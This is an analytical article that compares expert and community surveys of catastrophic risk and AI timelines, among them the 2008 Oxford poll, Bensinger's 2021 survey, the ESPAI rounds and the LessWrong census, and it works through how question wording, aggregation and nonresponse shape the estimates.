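People who work on catastrophic risks began giving probabilities in surveys a few months before the first census. In July 2008, participants at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table shows some of the medians that Sandberg and Bostrom published.

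| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

AI is the only danger in the table with the same median estimate for a billion deaths and for extinction. Participants evidently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For an engineered pandemic, the median for extinction is a fifth of the median for a billion deaths.

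The census threshold falls between the last two columns, so the participants' median would have been about 5% for an AI catastrophe of that size and somewhere between 2% and 10% for an engineered pandemic. They might have ranked either one first on the census question.

The overall figure of 19% for extinction implies more pessimism than the 20% median for a global catastrophe in the 2009 census. Every extinction is also a global catastrophe, so if the Oxford participants were consistent, their median on the census question would have been at least 19%. It would probably have been well above that, since they thought several dangers much likelier to kill a billion people than to kill everyone. Some of this difference may be real, because people who travel to a conference on global catastrophes have usually already decided that the subject deserves attention.

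The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom advised caution about its results. They don't give the number of respondents. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total for a danger when it is split into separate parts.

### Rob Bensinger's survey of 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. The recipients included current staff at MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, academic researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and people who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four of them, about 38%, replied.

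Both questions were about the chance that the future will turn out "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. In one, the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and the median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. In the other, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

Some respondents gave very different answers to the two questions. One put the danger from too little research at 20% and the danger from AI systems going against their deployers' intentions at 90%, reasoning that safety research was necessary but far from sufficient. Respondents also disagreed widely with each other, with one answering 2% and another 96% to the question about intentions.

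The survey's estimates were lower than Bensinger had predicted but higher than one reader expected. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the one about research, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did. The reader had collected about 15 earlier estimates from people in the field, found that the survey's were around the fourth highest, and asked why a survey of 44 people hadn't produced estimates near the middle.

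One proposed explanation was that people understate their fears in public because a high number could make them sound like cranks. One reader admitted feeling uneasy about writing 65% even on an anonymous form. The person who collected the estimates objected that earlier anonymous surveys, including the one in Oxford, had also produced lower figures, which reluctance to speak publicly can't explain.

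The closest comparison was another team's anonymous survey, with 75 respondents from many of the same organisations. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. These figures were lower than Bensinger's, but they should have been higher because the question included deliberate misuse and bad governance as well as AI systems that go wrong.

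Readers and organisers offered several explanations for the gap:

- **Who answered.** Of the people who named their employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, against 1 of 43 in the other. The MIRI group's mean on the question about intentions was 80%.
- **The answer format.** Bensinger asked for a number. The other team's respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.
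- **The surveyor.** Respondents knew that Bensinger thought the risk high, and some had followed a forum argument on the subject just before answering.
- **The wording.** Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's value as drastic. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition many in the field use, reserves the term existential catastrophe for losing most of it.

MIRI's share of respondents explains only part of the gap. Removing its five declared employees lowers the mean on the question about intentions from about 40% to about 35%, 12 points above the other survey's mean. Among people who named a different employer, the mean was 28%, 5 points above the other survey's, but the median was 26%, compared with 10% there. The other survey's list of options could explain some of that difference, since a list with many small numbers would lower typical answers.

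None of these figures is directly comparable to a census median. The census covers every cause of catastrophe, while Bensinger's questions cover only AI, which should make Bensinger's numbers lower. Two other differences raise them: Bensinger set no deadline, and the questions also count futures in which everyone survives but AI has taken permanent control. When the other team added a 50-year deadline to its question, the median fell from 10% to 5% and the mean from 23% to 12%. So a median of 30% for AI alone, against 20% for all catastrophes in the 2016 census, doesn't prove that the researchers were more pessimistic than the forum's readers.

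### The leaders' survey of February 2026

The newest estimates come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who allowed publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people put the risk at 70% or more.

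The 2024 census had a median of 30% and a mean of 38.7%, and the middle half of its answers ran from 10% to 65%. With 59 people in one group and 236 in the other, the difference in means could easily be due to chance. The leaders' answers were less spread out, but as a group they were no more worried than LessWrong's readers. If some census respondents misread the double negative in their question, the true difference could be even smaller.

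Leaders and census respondents who gave the same number may have expected different things. The leaders could count permanent rule by AI over a living population, but not a plague from which the survivors recover, and the reverse was true for census respondents. One leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and might give the census a far lower number. Another got most of their estimate from disasters such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation, and would probably give the census a similar or higher number.

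The leaders also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not call a world without present-day humans disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives even now.

Critics of the survey objected to the choice of invitees. One estimated that they represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and added that the organisers had recommended memos arguing for some of the positions the survey then measured. An organiser replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos. Another reader noted that people who think AI is not very dangerous, or that AGI is far off, rarely become leaders in AI safety. The census has a milder form of this problem, because its respondents choose to use a forum where the subject comes up constantly.

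The leaders' answers on funding show why the EA Survey's ratings can't stand in for probabilities. They rated the resources each cause should get from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), and gave an average of −0.14 to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with its makers'. A group with a median risk estimate of 25% leaned slightly towards spending less to prevent what many of them regard as a main source of that risk. They gave an average of +0.78 to preventing people from using AI to seize power, which many thought was neglected. Some may also have assumed a fixed budget, so that more for one cause meant less for another.

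### When the leaders expect AGI

The organisers also asked for the year by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. They defined AGI as AI that can "fully automate the vast majority (>90%) of roles in the 2025 economy", doing each job better and more cheaply than people. This has to be technically feasible, but employers need not have adopted it. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. Forty-eight people gave a year for a 25% chance, and their median was 2030.

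The leaders' median of 2033 is near two census medians. In December 2023 respondents expected AI to do experts' intellectual tasks by 2030, and in 2024 they expected the Singularity by 2040. The leaders' AGI is harder to reach than the expert question's AI in one respect, because it must do some physical work, such as construction or cutting hair, which more than 10% of jobs involve. One leader said that counting only computer jobs would bring their dates forward by one to three years. The same shift would move the leaders' median to between 2030 and 2032, so the definition alone could explain the whole gap between 2030 and 2033. The leaders also answered more than two years after the 2023 respondents and had seen much more progress.

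The seven-year gap between 2033 and 2040 is harder to interpret. The leaders gave dates for AGI, and the Singularity may come well after that. They also gave cumulative probabilities, which allow for AGI never arriving, while census respondents since 2012 have had to assume that a Singularity will happen. This second difference matters little for the leaders, because none of them gave a date later than 2045, which leaves little room for serious doubt that AGI will arrive.

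Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

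## How do machine learning researchers' estimates compare?

In 2013, AI researchers expected human-level machines decades sooner than LessWrong's readers expected the Singularity. Ten years later, the readers gave the earlier date, 2040 compared with the researchers' 2047, but the gap disappears if only researchers who answered in the same form as the census are counted. The typical researcher gives about a 5% chance that advanced AI ends extremely badly for humanity. That is far below the 30% median for a global catastrophe in the 2024 census, but the two questions describe different events.

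### Müller and Bostrom's poll

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll they ran from November 2012 to spring 2013, between two censuses. They wrote to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most cited living authors in the field.

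Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming science continued without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". ESPAI's definition is stricter, requiring machines to beat human workers at every task.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
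|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The 18% in the bottom row is the average probability the experts gave, not the share of them who expected a catastrophe. The estimate is also conditional on HLMI existing at some point, and it has no deadline for the catastrophe.

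The overall figures are heavily influenced by the people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave the earliest median date and the highest estimate of catastrophe. The other three groups all had medians of 2048 or later. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences from which the AGI group and one other were drawn, and so many people in those groups probably answered because they knew who was asking. The two technical groups, who mostly didn't know them, gave a median date of 2050 and an average of about 7% for catastrophe.

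The results of older polls that Müller and Bostrom collected also depend on who attended. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of 123 people thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. At the 2011 Winter Intelligence Conference, 35 people gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence, a difference that five years of progress hardly explains.

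### Whom ESPAI reaches

The organisers of ESPAI invite people who have published at leading AI venues, rather than hand-picking participants. In 2016 and 2022 they used NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 the organisers invited a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 people answered.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which extended the list to six venues. The organisers collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them and reached 18,459 working inboxes. Of the people reached, 2,778 (15%) answered. The organisers had first invited two small pilot groups and offered one of them a $50 reward. That group answered much more often, so they offered the reward to everyone.

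Most questions went to a random subset of the 2,778 respondents, so each subset should resemble the whole group. The main HLMI question had 1,714 answers, the question on the automation of all jobs had 774, and each of the 39 questions on narrower tasks had about 250.

Random assignment also lets the organisers test their wording by showing each random half of respondents a different version of a question. The census has never done this with its catastrophe question. If Screwtape had given the contradictory 2023 heading to only a random half of respondents, comparing the halves would have revealed how many people it misled.

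### From three answers to one date

Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a time, such as a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The organisers then fit a gamma distribution to the three points, using a curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. One number sets the curve's shape and another stretches it along the time axis. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points, so it only approximates the person's answers.

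To pool the group, the organisers average the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first person's probability that HLMI exists by time *t*, and there are *n* people, the pooled curve is

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*

and the published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. That differs from the census method, which takes the middle of everyone's single dates. Three invented researchers show how far apart the two can be:

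| Researcher | Chance of HLMI by 2040 | Chance by 2050 | Own 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 2035 |
| B | 50% | 70% | 2040 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 2100 |
| Average chance | 38% | 53% | – |

The median of their own dates is 2040, but the average curve is at 38% in that year and reaches 50% around 2048. The disagreements in the example are the same in both calculations, but averaging gives more weight to C's long wait.

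Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the pooling involve judgement calls, such as how to treat people who think HLMI will never come. When someone wrote "never", the organisers entered 100 million years, so that person's curve stays near zero for the whole century and makes the pooled date later. The census median leaves such people out.

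The organisers also corrected answers that a census organiser would probably have had to delete. If someone wrote 2033 instead of a number of years, the organisers subtracted 2023 and recorded 10. They threw out answers from people whose probabilities fell for later dates, a mistake that 196 participants made at least once.

### Every task, or every job?

The researchers' estimated date for HLMI changed little over six years, then jumped within a single year. The figures below come from the October 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

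| ESPAI round | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts first published 2059 for the 2022 round, and later changes to the code and the data cleaning moved it by a year.

The thirteen-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be noise. The move to six venues doesn't explain it, since authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. Dates for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a task already expected within five years can't move thirteen years closer. But 15 of the 18 tasks that the organisers compared with 2016 had moved later since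 then, so the researchers don't seem to have based their HLMI date on their views about particular tasks.

The last column shows the oddest result in the survey. In 2023, researchers expected all jobs to become fully automatable 69 years after machines could beat people at every task, and the gap was more than 60 years in every round. The organisers called a job fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and in both questions respondents were meant to ignore whether anyone would actually use the machines. It is hard to see which jobs would be left once machines could beat people at every task.

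Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question on jobs came after a run of others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. The preparation seems the likelier cause. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably answer with that job in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract enough to sound like a general statement about clever machines. (The commonest suggestions for the last job were in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions.)

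The same survey gives 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the automation of all occupations, mostly because the first question asks about tasks and the second about occupations. The HLMI date is the better one to compare with the census because it is based on twice as many answers, and because the census question asks about a general change in what machines can do, not the automation of a list of occupations.

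### Asking for years or for probabilities

Half of the ESPAI respondents estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists. The other half estimate the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. A respondent with consistent beliefs would give the same probability curve in either format.

In 2022, the aggregate forecast was 29 years until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) among people who answered in years, and 46 among those who answered in probabilities. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. The organisers had also found in 2016 that answering in years led to earlier dates. They don't know which question format is more accurate, so they combine the two with equal weight.

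The gap between the two versions of the question was 17 years in both rounds, and the estimates from both versions fell by 12 years between 2022 and 2023. The wording therefore greatly affects the estimated date but hardly affects the change, which is a good reason to trust the drop more than either year's number. One possible cause of the gap is caution. A researcher who has to state a probability for each of three fixed dates can play safe by giving low numbers for all of them, while one who has to name a year for an even chance may well pick a near one. Nobody has tested that explanation.

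Where researchers grew up, or at least studied, matters nearly as much. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

### The census and the researchers, year by year

The census and the first version of the ESPAI question ask for a year, as Müller and Bostrom did. The table therefore gives the researchers' date twice where possible, once from all the answers and once only from people who answered in years.

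| Period | Researchers' date for HLMI | Only those who answered in years | Census median for the Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040 | 2040 | 2089 |
| 2016 | 2061 | – | After 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2051 | 2043 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 2024 | – | – | 2040 |

The census figure in the first row is from 2013. HLMI and the Singularity are also different events, possibly years apart. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, and the median answer was 75%. Adding all 30 years to their HLMI date of 2040 gives 2070, still well before the census's 2089. Starting from 2050, the date from the two technical groups, gives 2080. In 2013, the experts who answered expected advanced AI sooner than LessWrong's readers did, even though the forum had a reputation for believing it was imminent.

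In 2016 the researchers' estimate for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061, while the census's true median date for the Singularity could lie anywhere from 2061 to 2150. The community therefore certainly didn't expect the Singularity sooner than the researchers did, unless the researchers would have dated it long after HLMI.

For 2022, the community's date is 17 years earlier than the researchers' in the pooled column and 8 years earlier among those who answered in years. Part of the gap is due to survey timing. The researchers answered between June and August 2022, and the census respondents answered the following January and February, after the release of ChatGPT. Fourteen months after their 2022 survey, the researchers' date had moved 13 years earlier.

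The census has no estimate from the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, but the researchers were surveyed then, and their predicted date had barely moved since 2016. If the forum's readers behaved like the researchers, most of their shift also came after ChatGPT. This inference is weak, because the forum's readers changed their estimates much more, and many of them follow AI more closely than a specialist in a field like image segmentation would.

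The two surveys of late 2023 took place within two months of each other and make the best comparison. Which group was sooner depends on three adjustments that pull in different directions:

- Matching the form of the question removes the gap, with 2040 on both sides.
- Allowing for a wait between HLMI and the Singularity brings the gap back. The median ESPAI respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within 30, so even odds fall somewhere in between. That puts the researchers' equivalent of a Singularity between 2042 and 2070.
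- Counting people who expect no Singularity at all, as ESPAI's pooling does, would move the census median later than 2040, though no later than 2060.

The second adjustment is also unreliable. HLMI in ESPAI includes physical work, and the researchers thought it would be 17 years before machines could wire a new house. A self-improving AI of the kind Yudkowsky described could surpass everyone before any robot can do that. In 2023 the community probably expected the Singularity somewhat sooner than the researchers did, though by much less than the 17-year gap in 2022.

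Dates from other sources have since become earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Researchers would very likely give dates earlier than 2047 if surveyed again now.

### The 5% and the 10%

ESPAI respondents answer two kinds of question about disaster. In the first, which everyone sees, they assume HLMI will exist and divide 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity "in the long run", from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

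The second kind has three versions, and each person sees one at random. The table gives the median, with the mean in brackets.

| Outcome | 2022 | 2023 | Share giving 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | 38% |
| Future AI causes extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control the AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | 51% |
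| The same from any AI advance, within 100 years | – | 5% (14.4%) | 41% |

The estimate for loss of control ought to be the lower one, because every case in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity is also a case in which AI destroys humanity. In 2023, however, its mean was about three points higher, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce with groups of 1,321 and 661. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Describing how the disaster would happen seems to make people think it more probable, much as Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that splitting a danger into parts would inflate the total.

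The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% reflects a small difference in answers. Researchers tend to give round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once half the group answers 10% or more. In one version 47% did, and in the other 51% did.

In 2023, 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The mean probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while estimates on the extinction questions did not change, so it is hard to say whether the field became less worried.

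Specialists gave lower or vaguer answers in other surveys. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and 524 took part. The 373 who answered the question on long-run outcomes gave a median probability of 2% to extremely bad ones. Respondents worked in universities more often than non-respondents and had published less influential work. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

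Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and others, in which forecasters with good track records put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, AI experts at 3% and general experts on existential risk at 4.75%. The 3% doesn't really conflict with ESPAI's 5%, because ESPAI's figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction and Karger's study included few AI experts. The forecasters do seem to disagree with everyone else.

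In February 2026, leaders in work on existential risk answered the question closest in wording to ESPAI's 100-year version. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the machine learning researchers' figure. Although their question covered every cause and not only AI, these specialists are plainly more worried than the researchers who build the technology.

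### The 85% who didn't answer

When the 2023 results came out, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. People who fear AI may be more likely to spend 15 minutes on a questionnaire about its future than people who find the subject silly, and 85% of the recipients didn't answer.

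In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They make up just under 9% of everyone the organisers contacted. For the median of the whole field to be 5% or more, about 49% of nonrespondents would have to hold the same view. The median would therefore stay at 5% or more if nonrespondents were slightly less worried than respondents, but would fall below 5% if the share holding that view were more than about nine points lower among them. A 15% response rate is normal for such surveys, but that doesn't rule out a gap this large.

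Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the objection in an FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025. She first argues that recipients couldn't easily tell what the survey would cover. The invitation email described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and the survey first mentioned extinction on its third page. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and some of them had probably not reached that page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so few can have quit in disgust.

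The organisers' reputation may also have affected who responded. AI Impacts has ties to people who worry about AI, and some recipients may have recognised the name. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and the response rate for each was between 8% and 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because the emails also differed in other ways.

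The best evidence on whether worry drove people to take part comes from a question about how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called the subject a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave a median 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. If worry had driven people to take part, the median among those who had thought little about the subject should have been lower.

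That is a good answer to the claim that safety enthusiasts produced the result, but a weaker answer to the concern that people stayed away because they dislike the whole exercise. In 2024 the organisers gave recipients a link to explain why they were declining. Two of the 12 people who used it said, among other things, that they wanted to prevent the outcomes they expected from such research. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of emails are too few to show how common that motive is, but Grace guesses that it accounts for at most about a tenth of the refusals.

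Response rates also differed among the groups that Grace's team could count. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they are only about a tenth of the field. Researchers who had studied in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk of disaster, so a sample that represented them fully might have been a little more worried.

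Another objection is that people unused to very small probabilities write 5% when they mean something tiny. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower if they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0 or 1, not to 5, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give somewhat higher numbers than the rest. The first reply is convincing for the median, but Karger's result still makes it hard to treat any of these probabilities as more than a rough expression of concern.

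Grace concedes that respondents may not have been thinking of extinction when they answered questions about outcomes "similar" to it, a weakness that matters more for the comparison with the census. Several respondents described other disasters in their written comments. The questions were broader than headlines about AI wiping out humanity suggested.

### Researcher surveys since 2023

The 2024 round of ESPAI has taken place, but its results do not seem to have been published. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for results newer than 2023 in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that they should be out soon. The October FAQ also listed them as "coming soon", and a reader later quoted that phrase in a comment and added "bump".

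In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey of researchers that was about 50% larger than ESPAI's 2023 round. According to Grace, only 4% of the people the team contacted answered, and the team excluded a fifth of the completed forms. Grace runs a competing survey, but the response rates are a fair comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts over several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the same year. A quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

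*Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader who checked the full report thought this summary misdescribed the experts' answers. Neither figure is a date for HLMI or a probability of catastrophe.

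The newest survey suggests that researchers have become more wary. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new poll favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. ESPAI didn't offer stopping as an option, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Support for a slowdown is also weak evidence of how likely someone thinks a disaster is.

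### Why the two risk figures can't be subtracted

The 2024 census median of 30% for a global catastrophe and the researchers' 5% for an extremely bad outcome from AI do not imply that pandemics, nuclear war and everything else account for the remaining 25 points or so. Subtracting one estimate from the other would be a mistake even if both came from one person with perfectly consistent beliefs.

Suppose a hypothetical respondent, Clara, answers both surveys. She thinks there is an 80% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, if it does, a 25% chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad. This implies a 20% overall chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. She expects half of that risk to fall after 2100, and thinks that in half of the remaining cases AI would take permanent control while most people stayed alive. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that something unrelated to AI kills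 more than 90% of humanity before 2100.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if HLMI exists (Clara's ESPAI answer) | 25% |
| Extremely bad outcome, allowing for HLMI never existing | 20% |
| The part of it that happens before 2100 | 10% |
| The part before 2100 that kills more than 90% of people | 5% |
| Catastrophe before 2100 from other causes | 5% |
| Any global catastrophe before 2100 (Clara's census answer) | 10% |

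Subtracting Clara's ESPAI answer from Clara's census answer gives minus 15%, but the true figure for other causes is 5%. The ESPAI question has no deadline, counts a takeover without mass death, and assumes that HLMI exists, so Clara can give it a higher answer without contradiction.

Subtracting one median from another is also unreliable because the two medians can come from different people. For example, three people might give a global catastrophe 10%, 20% and 60%, and give the part due to AI 1%, 15% and 5%, using the same definitions for both. The medians are 20% and 5%, which leaves 15% for other causes. But the three people's figures for other causes are 9%, 5% and 55%, with a median of 9%. The real surveys also use different definitions and have almost entirely different respondents. A typical census respondent is a programmer, while a typical ESPAI respondent has just published a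 machine learning paper. To find the share of catastrophe risk due to AI, an organiser would have to ask the same people for both probabilities, with one definition and one deadline, and subtract one from the other for each person before taking a median.

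## Which of these forecasts can already be checked?

Nobody can yet check the two main census forecasts, because the catastrophe question runs to 2100 and the median year for the Singularity is 2040. Some smaller forecasts have come due, nearly all about how fast AI would improve. Census respondents expected GPT-5 earlier than it arrived. Machine learning researchers were about right on the milestones of the first few years after 2016, but then expected progress in mathematics to be much slower than it was.

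### Why the main forecasts have to wait

The Singularity question may be hard to settle even in 2040, because a respondent who pictured Yudkowsky's self-improving AI and one who pictured Hanson's jump in economic growth could disagree about whether it had happened.

The catastrophe forecasts have a clearer test, but the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence for the lower estimates. Suppose one person in the 2009 census put the risk before 2100 at 20%, another put it at 50%, and both assumed the risk was the same each year. The first estimate implies about a 96% chance of reaching late 2026 without a catastrophe, and the second about 87%. Someone who found the two estimates equally plausible in 2009 should now favour the lower one by only 52 to 48.

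### The short deadlines of 2023

Screwtape's 2023 census included four questions that would have answers within about a year. The call for responses, *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023), gave 2 January 2024 as the planned closing date, so respondents were forecasting GPT-5 a year ahead and the other three events four to seven months ahead.

The median of 471 answers put the chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public, free or paid, before the end of 2024 at 60%. OpenAI announced the model on 7 August 2025, a little over seven months after that deadline, in *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025). Semafor reported that all users, including those on the free tier, would get it that day.

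The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The median answer on GPT-5 was 60% and the event didn't happen, so the score is (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome, so it would have beaten the median answer here.

| Question | Median | Outcome | Brier score of the median |
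|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 before the end of 2024 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A language model makes things up no more often than human experts, by 1 May 2024 | 20% | Almost certainly no | 0.04 |
| The Dow Jones share index is higher on 1 July 2024 than on 1 December 2023 | 66% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Hamas still rules Gaza on 1 June 2024 | 35% | No, read strictly | 0.12 |

The average of 0.16 is respectable, but it covers only four questions, and the answer to the last, on Gaza, is debatable. That question required Hamas to be operating freely, providing services and collecting taxes, which it could hardly do in the middle of the war. If the answer were yes, the average would rise to 0.23.

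The language model question was also hard to settle. Respondents estimated the chance that a model at least as capable as GPT-4 in other ways would exist that "hallucinates in typical conversations on questions where human experts exist" about as rarely as the experts do. Hallucinating means confidently stating something false. Two Metaculus questions support a "no". *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved to 13 May 2024, twelve days after the census deadline, and beating GPT-4 is much easier than matching experts. *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (Metaculus, 2023) had a deadline of June 2025 and still resolved to no. Both cover only OpenAI, but no rival had plausibly solved the problem by May 2024 either.

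Scoring only the median answers makes the respondents look more accurate than they were on average. For an event that didn't happen, the average of everyone's Brier scores equals the mean answer squared plus the standard deviation squared. For the language model question, that is 0.278² + 0.221², or about 0.13, three times the median's score, because a quarter of respondents had answered 40% or more. Screwtape noticed at the time that the group was more optimistic on this question than traders on the prediction market Manifold.

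Screwtape later scored individuals on these four questions plus two calibration questions, one about their own IQ and one about the weight of a Mars rover. Only 80 people had answered all six. Their average score was 0.21, and a quarter of them scored about 0.25 or worse, no better than always answering 50%. People with more than five years in the community averaged 0.20, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The best scorer had read less than a quarter of the Sequences and had been in the community for under two years.

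The GPT-5 miss is weaker evidence about respondents' sense of AI progress than it looks, because the forecast depended on a product name. OpenAI released other new models in 2024, including o1, which reasons at length before answering, and could have called one of them GPT-5.

### The researchers' milestones from 2016

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked 32 of the narrow-task forecasts from the 2016 ESPAI round. For each task, as for HLMI, researchers had named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it being feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore did the check in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a laboratory could need up to a year to build a system for a feasible task, only forecasts for the first five and a half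 years could be checked.

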